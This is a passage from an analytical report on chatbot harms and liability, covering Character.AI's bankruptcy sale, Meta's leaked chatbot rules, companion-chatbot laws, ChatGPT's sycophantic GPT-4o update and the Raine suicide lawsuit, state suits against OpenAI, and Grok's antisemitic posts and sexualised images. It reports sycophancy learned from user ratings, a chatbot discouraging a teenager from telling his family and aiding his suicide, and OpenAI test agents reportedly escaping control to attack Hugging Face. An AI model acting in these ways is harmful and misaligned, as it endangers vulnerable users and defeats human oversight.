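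But many AI companies lose money and survive because investors keep funding them. Koebler noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised money, and that Google and Meta can subsidise AI with advertising revenue. Character.AI could do neither. According to Rijo's account of the declaration, the lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. Many employees also left because they doubted the company would last.

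The lawsuits probably hurt Character.AI more by deterring investors than through legal bills. Computing costs caused the company's losses, and the lawsuits made it harder to find anyone who would finance them. Investors also had other reasons to stay away, because the company had lost its founders to Google in 2024 and no longer developed its own models. Losing underage users seems to have contributed less to the bankruptcy than computing costs or the lawsuits did, because revenue kept rising without those users.

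### From $2.7 billion to a bankruptcy auction

The amounts that investors and buyers put on the business had fallen enormously.

| Date | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Investors' valuation of the whole company | $1 billion |
| August 2024 | Google's licence for the technology and its hiring of the founders | $2.7 billion |
| October 2026 | Disney's bid for a non-exclusive licence and some other assets | $20 million |
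| November 2026 | Opening bid for the app, brand, models and user accounts | $10 million, plus some liabilities |
| December 2026 | Winning bid for the same business | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for Character.AI's app and ongoing business with a bid of a little over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International (2026). It had made the opening bid of $10 million and more than tripled its offer against at least one rival. With Disney's $20 million bid, the total is a little over $52 million, about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation and 2% of what Google paid. The court still has to approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

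These payments bought different things. Google paid for Shazeer, De Freitas and a licence to the technology, but not the app. Much of the company's value had left with its founders two months before Garcia sued, so the fall in price can't be used to measure what the lawsuits cost.

Google's deal also changed who stood to lose money from the lawsuits. Much of the $2.7 billion reportedly went to the company's shareholders, so people who had profited from the early growth were paid before the first family sued. The company itself faced the lawsuits with few assets. It entered bankruptcy with more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, while the two deals would bring in about $45 million in cash before bankruptcy costs.

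A family that sued now would have to compete with other creditors for that money. It would also struggle to sue a new owner of the app, because the contract for the $10 million bid required a court order declaring that the buyer had no liability for earlier "user interactions", as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The threat of damages deters a start-up less when its founders and investors can take their money out first, leaving only the remainder to pay claims. Suing Google and the founders was one way around this, since they could still pay.

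### The states' conditions for the sale

The company's most sensitive asset was its users' conversations. The sale as first proposed covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they would expect from any buyer. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports nine conditions, including effective age checks, an end to characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers, and no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to.

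The draft sale contract that the company filed in November included none of the attorneys general's nine conditions on user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The signed version added statements by Character.AI about consent, age checks and minors, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer did not promise to follow any privacy or safety rules after that.

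Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, a day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the buyer's financial backer secret. By then 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, arguing that state law barred the company from selling chats that users had created as minors, and that bankruptcy did not cancel its promise not to sell people's data.

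Their pressure apparently worked in part. The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, and the company now says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. It also says Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform to operate it, not to trade in data.

That exclusion still depends on knowing who is under 18, and the states suspect that the company holds many children's data in accounts registered to adults. Removing the chats would not remove the models that the company had trained on them, so the attorneys general asked the court to exclude those models too. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy algorithms built from improperly obtained data. In 2022, for example, the weight-loss company WW International had to destroy models built from young children's personal information.

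### Meta's leaked rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also offered chatbots that played characters, and teenagers could use them. On 14 August 2025 Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

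Outsiders had to infer Character.AI's standards from what its chatbots wrote, but Meta had put its standards in writing, so it could not blame an unpredictable model or an unusually persistent user. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked. Reuters also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had earlier complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

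Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies before the end of the month. Meta then said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic conversations with them. In October it announced that it would let parents switch off private chats with AI characters, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to those characters while it built a new version.

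Meta thus ended up with a policy close to Character.AI's five months after a leak, without first losing a court case over its chatbots. It had much less to lose from the suspension than Character.AI, which was cutting off customers of its only product. Meta earned nearly all of its roughly $200 billion of revenue in 2025 from advertising on its social networks, which teenagers could still use.

The leak did Meta little harm that outsiders can measure. Its shares barely moved on the day of the report or the day after. In September the Federal Trade Commission included Meta in the same inquiry as Character.AI. The inquiry brought Meta legal work but no fine. This account excludes Meta's 2026 settlement over social media because it resolved claims about the company's social networks, not its chatbots.

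Meta's response is some evidence that a company will act without first suffering a large financial loss when the precaution is cheap and the failure is hard to defend. Meta may also have expected worse if it did nothing, given the lawsuits that Character.AI was already facing.

### Companion chatbot laws

New York's law on companion chatbots was the first such state law to take effect, on 5 November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and must refer that person to a crisis service. During continued use, they must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

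California's law, SB 243, which Garcia had campaigned for, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to publish their procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. It also adds protections for users they know to be minors, including break reminders every three hours and measures against sexually explicit content. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services.

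SB 243 also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. If 10,000 users each proved one violation, the operator would owe at least $10 million, as much as the opening bid for Character.AI's app. Injured users still have to show harm, but because the law creates a duty, they don't have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a defective product.

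SB 243's protections for minors have the same weakness that Kentucky found in Character.AI's restriction. They apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which may discourage it from checking users' ages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said the bill could lead to a total ban on minors using such products.

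Whoever takes over Character.AI will have to follow these laws, and the attorneys general have told the bankruptcy court that the platform can't change hands without the safeguards they require. The laws also apply to its competitors, which are growing quickly. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure for the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Many of the companies behind these apps may be too small to pay large damages, so a state's power to order changes before anyone is hurt may matter more than the threat of a lawsuit afterwards.

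## ChatGPT: the flattering GPT-4o update and the lawsuits, 2025–2026

OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant, while Character.AI set out to sell emotional conversation, but many people began confiding in ChatGPT too. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, made the chatbot flatter people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good, is commercially harder to fix than advice to eat rocks or Sydney's threats, because many users like it. By November 2026 ten American states and the plaintiffs in dozens of private cases were suing OpenAI.

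### How an update taught ChatGPT to flatter

OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the failure on paying too much attention to "short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called the first account "relatively thin" but likened the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes reinforcement learning, the part of fine-tuning that went wrong. Several reward signals score each answer the model writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. What the model learns depends on how much weight each signal gets.

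The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in the weights given to different training signals can reverse what a model learns. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Once users' ratings count for more than a third, training pushes the model towards flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem that a model can learn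 to exploit the quirks of the people who judge it instead of improving its answers.

### The tests it passed and the testers who objected

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users. Its own experts also talked to the model. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

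None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) notes that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

Engineers had produced many candidate versions, and the one that stood out in the A/B test came to be called HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

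OpenAI and its employees differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers had felt the behaviour was "slightly off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's managers had a more specific warning than the company's account suggests. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the measurements looked good.

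OpenAI presented this as a choice between positive data and a few people's subjective impressions. Although a company that let every uneasy tester stop a release would release very little, the A/B test was weak evidence for this update. OpenAI had just trained the model to produce answers that users rate highly, and the test measured whether users liked the answers. A good result was likely whether or not the answers were good for users. The testers were the only part of the process that could have caught answers that users liked but that were bad for them.

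### Out by Friday, withdrawn by Tuesday

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

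The repair was quick, partly because the fault was so visible and partly because OpenAI still had the previous version to go back to, but it was incomplete. That version, GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back no further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding that it didn't want to lose. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went on using a chatbot with a milder version of the same fault.

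OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good.
- It would test for sycophancy before each release.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision, and volunteers would sometimes try a model first.
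- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because, if it had applied in April, the testers' unease could have stopped the release of HH. OpenAI still decides when the rule applies, and outsiders rarely learn about launches that are blocked. In 2026, however, the company did hold back a model that fell short in its alignment tests.

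### Counting return visits

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of its products. Turley said this was "controversial at the time" because researchers had judged their work by how impressive it was rather than how often people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

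OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the metric by saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful. That is surely true of most users, but the metric also rises when a lonely or deluded person returns because the chatbot agrees with everything they say. The metric alone doesn't show why someone returned.

OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could be a sign of poor wellbeing. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since people who are already unhappy may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a company that tries to increase use per person will be encouraging some people who are doing badly to use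 its product more.

Some employees had raised the danger years earlier. In 2020 the app Replika used OpenAI's technology to offer people artificial friends, and many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. Colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

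### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he began talking with it about suicide in March 2025. The chatbot occasionally suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions and gave him practical help in its last messages. He died by suicide on 11 April. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman for wrongful death that August.

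HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew, came out two weeks after Adam's death, so it cannot have contributed to his death. He had been using earlier versions, which OpenAI had no plans to withdraw. The case therefore concerns more than whether the company made a mistake in one week of April.

After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Sydney had the same weakness. Hundreds of messages in one direction can outweigh the training that taught a model to refuse or to suggest help. The people most at risk are likely to have the longest conversations.

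In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam's suicidal thoughts began before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also said he had broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using the service for self-harm.

The first argument is serious because causation would be as hard to establish here as in Garcia's case against Character.AI. The hundred referrals are harder to interpret, because they show both that a safeguard worked many times and that ChatGPT had detected signs of danger each time and continued the conversation. The argument from the terms of use looks weakest, because OpenAI had no reliable check on users' ages then and manufacturers must generally guard against foreseeable misuse. Krueger's remark was about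 chatbots built to keep people engaged, not about Adam, but it suggests how plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI had foreseen this kind of use.

By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters went looking for these cases, so the count can't be used to estimate how common such crises are. California courts have since combined the private suits filed there into one coordinated proceeding, where a single judge handles the questions they share. A ruling on whether ChatGPT counts as a product, for example, would affect all of them, so each early ruling matters much more to both sides than it did in the Florida case against Character.AI.

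### Safeguards, and the number of people who might need them

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI set out its plans for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower "reasoning" model, which follows safety guidelines more consistently. The company also planned stronger protections for teenagers, easier access to emergency services and a way to add trusted contacts. It said a network of more than 90 physicians would advise it.

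The lawsuit probably sped up OpenAI's efforts to protect vulnerable users, but the company had already started. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, had presented work on the problem to colleagues in June. In early August the company had released a new default model, GPT-5, which was less flattering and challenged users' delusions. By the end of November OpenAI was also searching conversations for talk of suicide, suggesting breaks during long sessions and alerting parents if their children said they planned to harm themselves. Before 2025 its investigators had looked for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress in users.

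OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, reports that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two percentages to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, out of 800 million weekly users. Some people appear in more than one group.

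OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", which fits the percentages but is hard to reconcile with the number of people involved. The figures show how many people in danger an ordinary flaw in the model could reach within a week, but they don't show that ChatGPT causes distress, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic.

The estimates are also rough because, as OpenAI explains, rare conditions are difficult to count. Suppose 700 people in a million (0.07%) really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake. Counting all 1,629 as real cases would give more than twice the true number. A stricter detector would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more of those in trouble.

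### How much the later model improved

OpenAI evaluated the October 2025 version of GPT-5 by estimating how often it fell short in real conversations, having clinicians compare its answers with GPT-4o's, and running an automated test on difficult conversations.

| Subject | Fewer inadequate replies in real use than GPT-5 of August | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated test: share of good answers, August version to October version |
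|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All the measures improved, and the clinicians' ratings are probably the most trustworthy. The automated test grades answers against the same written guidelines that OpenAI used to train the model, so a high score partly shows that the model has learned the grading criteria. On psychosis and mania, its scores imply that poor answers fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%. The clinicians found a 39% reduction, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. They reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

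GPT-5, which had been the default model since August, gave a good answer only 27% of the time on OpenAI's own test of conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the lowest figure in the table. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so everyday performance was much better. Still, the company had released a model it considered safer to hundreds of millions of people before it had this test to check it.

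Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media also found progress when they compared the two models in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. However, it could not detect harmful patterns that built up over many messages. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, but the example it published tested whether the model would keep refusing requests for instructions, not whether it would notice a user getting steadily worse over several weeks.

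### The users who wanted the old model back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. They found the new model colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

In most of the earlier cases, such as chatbots threatening users or recommending glue on pizza, fixing the fault pleased nearly everyone. But a vocal group of customers valued the flattery and were paying for it. Removing it adds lost business to C, the cost of the precaution in the earlier formula. That loss is immediate, while any harm prevented is hard to see.

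In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. He said users could choose among personalities, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it. The same month Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in his message Turley described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

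OpenAI could have met this target without making ChatGPT more sycophantic, for example through better search or faster answers, and by then it was testing for sycophancy before each release. But the target was numerical and had a deadline, and keeping the promise to listen to uneasy testers depended on someone being willing to miss it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company had kept the model available for about six months after first trying to remove it, and for more than three months after its own clinicians judged the newer model safer. During that time, it reduced the risk by moving sensitive conversations to a safer model. By waiting until most of GPT-4o's users had switched to other models, OpenAI affected far fewer people than it had in the first attempt.

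### Ten states sue

State attorneys general warned OpenAI before any of them sued it. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to OpenAI and other companies. In December, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced a second letter, which demanded stronger safeguards from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025).

| Filed | Who sued | Main allegations | Legal grounds |
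|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI marketed ChatGPT, including to children, while concealing serious risks | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, product liability |
| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, each separately | ChatGPT harmed children and gave dangerous advice, and OpenAI misled people about its safety | State consumer protection laws |
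| 16 November 2026 | California | OpenAI tested dangerous AI agents without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it | Unfair competition, public nuisance |

Florida's suit was the first by a state, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'*. Gold reports in *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children* that the suit also seeks to make Altman "personally liable". If that succeeded, it would change incentives considerably, because a chief executive who can lose their own money has a reason for caution that shareholders may not share. The Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September.

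The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all eight states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

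The states filed separately so that each could use its own consumer law. In *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, Opsahl (2026) quotes Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, as wanting "Nebraska parents" on the jury. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said it would be foolish to wait for Congress, where members had submitted more than 150 AI bills but few had received a committee vote. With separate suits, OpenAI has eight chances to lose and a strong reason to settle with all the states at once. Meta reached such a settlement with nearly every state in August 2026, agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI's managers can hardly ignore that sum, although it is a poor forecast of what a chatbot case would cost because the claims against Meta were about social media.

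OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers and that rules should cover the whole industry, "not just one company". It had added a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. According to company figures in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Character.AI's users averaged about two hours, so most people clearly use the two products differently. But the states are not suing over the average teenager, and OpenAI's own study with MIT found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users.

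California's suit instead concerns AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models. In July 2026, the agents got onto the internet during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The eight states' suits also cover the escaped agents, according to Campbell (2026), in *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering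 children*.

### What a safety statement is worth

The suits over ChatGPT's users and the one over escaped agents all allege that OpenAI described itself as safer than it was. Florida says the company hid risks and played down dangerous errors. Iowa says OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while the chatbot was giving harmful advice. California says OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests but broke its own internal policies.

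By claiming deception, the states avoid some of the hardest questions in Raine. They don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because the wrong is misleading customers. The free-speech defence that Character.AI tried is also less likely to work, since American law gives little protection to misleading advertising and the words at issue are the company's own, not a model's. One state can also act for everyone the company misled. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 customers, the maximum would be $250 million.

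Before these suits, a company could treat a reassuring statement as nearly free advertising. The threat of penalties adds an expected cost. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a specific safety claim would bring in $20 million of business but has a 30% chance of being false. If it is false, a state has a 50% chance of proving it, and the penalty would then be $200 million. The company could spend $8 million on testing and repairs to reduce the chance that the claim is false to 10%. Or it could publish a slogan too vague to disprove, which would bring in only $5 million.

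| What the company does | Business gained | Testing and repairs | Expected penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the specific claim unchecked | $20 million | – | $30 million | –$10 million |
| Tests and repairs first, then makes the claim | $20 million | $8 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| Publishes a vague slogan | $5 million | – | – | $5 million |

The penalty makes the unchecked claim unprofitable, as intended. But with these numbers the company does best by being vague, which leaves its product no safer and its customers less informed. Florida's allegation of concealment matters because, if a company can also be liable for staying silent about risks it knows of, being vague carries an expected penalty too. In this example, an expected penalty above $3 million would make testing the better choice.

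Liability for concealing risks may discourage companies from measuring them, because a company can only conceal what it knows. OpenAI's figures on suicidal and psychotic users are the most useful ones any developer in these cases has published. They could help OpenAI in court, as evidence that it warned the public, or hurt it, as evidence that it knew how many vulnerable people it was serving. A lawyer might therefore advise a competitor never to collect such figures. Laws that require every company to report them would remove the incentive to avoid collecting them, and the reports on crisis referrals under California's SB 243 are a step in that direction.

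Candour can also hurt a company outside court. At the press conference announcing the suits, Bird quoted Altman's recent remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. "We refuse to accept that," she said. Altman had been unusually frank about a trade-off that every developer makes, which is nearly the opposite of falsely assuring people that a product is safe. Other executives may still decide that it is wiser not to mention the trade-off.

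### Growth through the scandals

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI apologised for the flattering update in April 2025, and more than 800 million that October, after the Raine suit. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but nothing suggests that many people left over sycophancy or the lawsuits.

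One reason is that most users never see the fault. By OpenAI's figures, more than 99% of them have no conversation in a given week that shows signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or unhealthy attachment, so they conclude from their own experience that the product is fine. Those who do have such conversations are often the least able to judge the answers. Customers also react against a chatbot they find cold much faster than against one that harms somebody else.

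ChatGPT lost ground to Google's Gemini in the United States during the first half of 2026, but the timing gives little reason to blame the scandals. OpenAI's managers had worried about competition since at least October 2025, and they attributed part of the problem to the safer model's lack of warmth. As ChatGPT gains users, the same error rate affects more people. If the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning has stayed at 0.15%, their number has risen from about 1.2 million to 1.8 million a week.

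## Grok: antisemitic posts and sexualised images, 2025–2026

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, marketed its chatbot Grok as less restricted than ChatGPT and other competitors. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, and around the turn of 2026 it produced millions of sexualised images, including altered photographs of real women and children. Over the same months xAI won a US defence contract, raised $20 billion and merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

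Both failures happened in public on X, which xAI had bought in March 2025. Anyone on X can prompt Grok by writing @grok in a post. Its reply appears publicly underneath, whereas a ChatGPT conversation stays private unless the user shares it.

### The prompt change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began answering questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt that told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also said employees would be prevented from changing the prompt without review, and a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

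### "MechaHitler"

Musk announced on 4 July that Grok had been "significantly improved". KnowTechie's *Grok and xAI apologize for “horrific behavior”* reports that Grok was soon posting antisemitic remarks, supporting Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". When a user asked on 8 July which twentieth-century figure would best deal with someone who had apparently celebrated the deaths of children in a Texas flood, Grok chose Hitler.

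xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and on 12 July the company apologised. Its account, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, was that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. They stayed live for 16 hours.

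xAI's staff ran ablations, removing parts of the system in turn to see which removal stopped the fault. They blamed three lines in Grok's instructions, which Willison (2025) reprints. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others instructed Grok to understand the tone of a post and reflect it, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The model reads the posts above a question along with its instructions, so in a thread full of hate speech these lines were in effect an instruction to write more of it. Grok's model itself hadn't changed, unlike Tay, which had learned from its abusers.

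xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". The ablations can't establish that. They show that the bad answers stopped when the lines were gone, but a model with different training might have followed the same lines and merely been rude. Musk himself partly blamed the model. He wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt but that too much garbage was coming in from the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes his complaint that the internet contains a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense, a smaller one of right-wing nonsense, and little in between.

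The safeguards promised in May did not prevent any of this. Publishing the system prompt did let outsiders see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that instruction after the posts about Hitler. But the instructions it eventually blamed came in through other code, so anyone checking only the published prompt would apparently have missed them. The review process did not stop the update, and the bad instructions ran for most of a day despite the promised monitoring. After apologising, xAI said it had removed the old code and reorganised the system, and it published the new prompt.

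xAI released a newer model, Grok 4, on 9 July. When people asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and answered "Hitler". xAI corrected this in a further update on 15 July. Articles about Sydney had fed back into the answers of Bing's chatbot in the same way.

The July episode did xAI little visible harm. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned on 9 July, but she had reportedly been planning her departure for months. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025) reported that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories had called xAI's culture "reckless" and "completely irresponsible". These researchers work for xAI's competitors, though they had no obvious need to criticise it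 publicly. On the day of the apology, Musk's car company Tesla announced that it was adding Grok to its vehicles, according to *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*.

### Undressing strangers on request

At the end of December 2025, X made it easier to edit pictures with Grok. Users began replying to photographs of women and children, asking Grok to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Grok made the images and posted them publicly. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reported that Musk at first joined in, reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

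The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, each estimated how many sexualised images Grok made. The newspaper's estimate appears in its article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), and the CCDH's figures appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
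|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days | 11 days from 29 December |
| All images by Grok | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| Sexualised share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Sexualised images | At least 1.8 million, of women | About 3 million, of adults and children |

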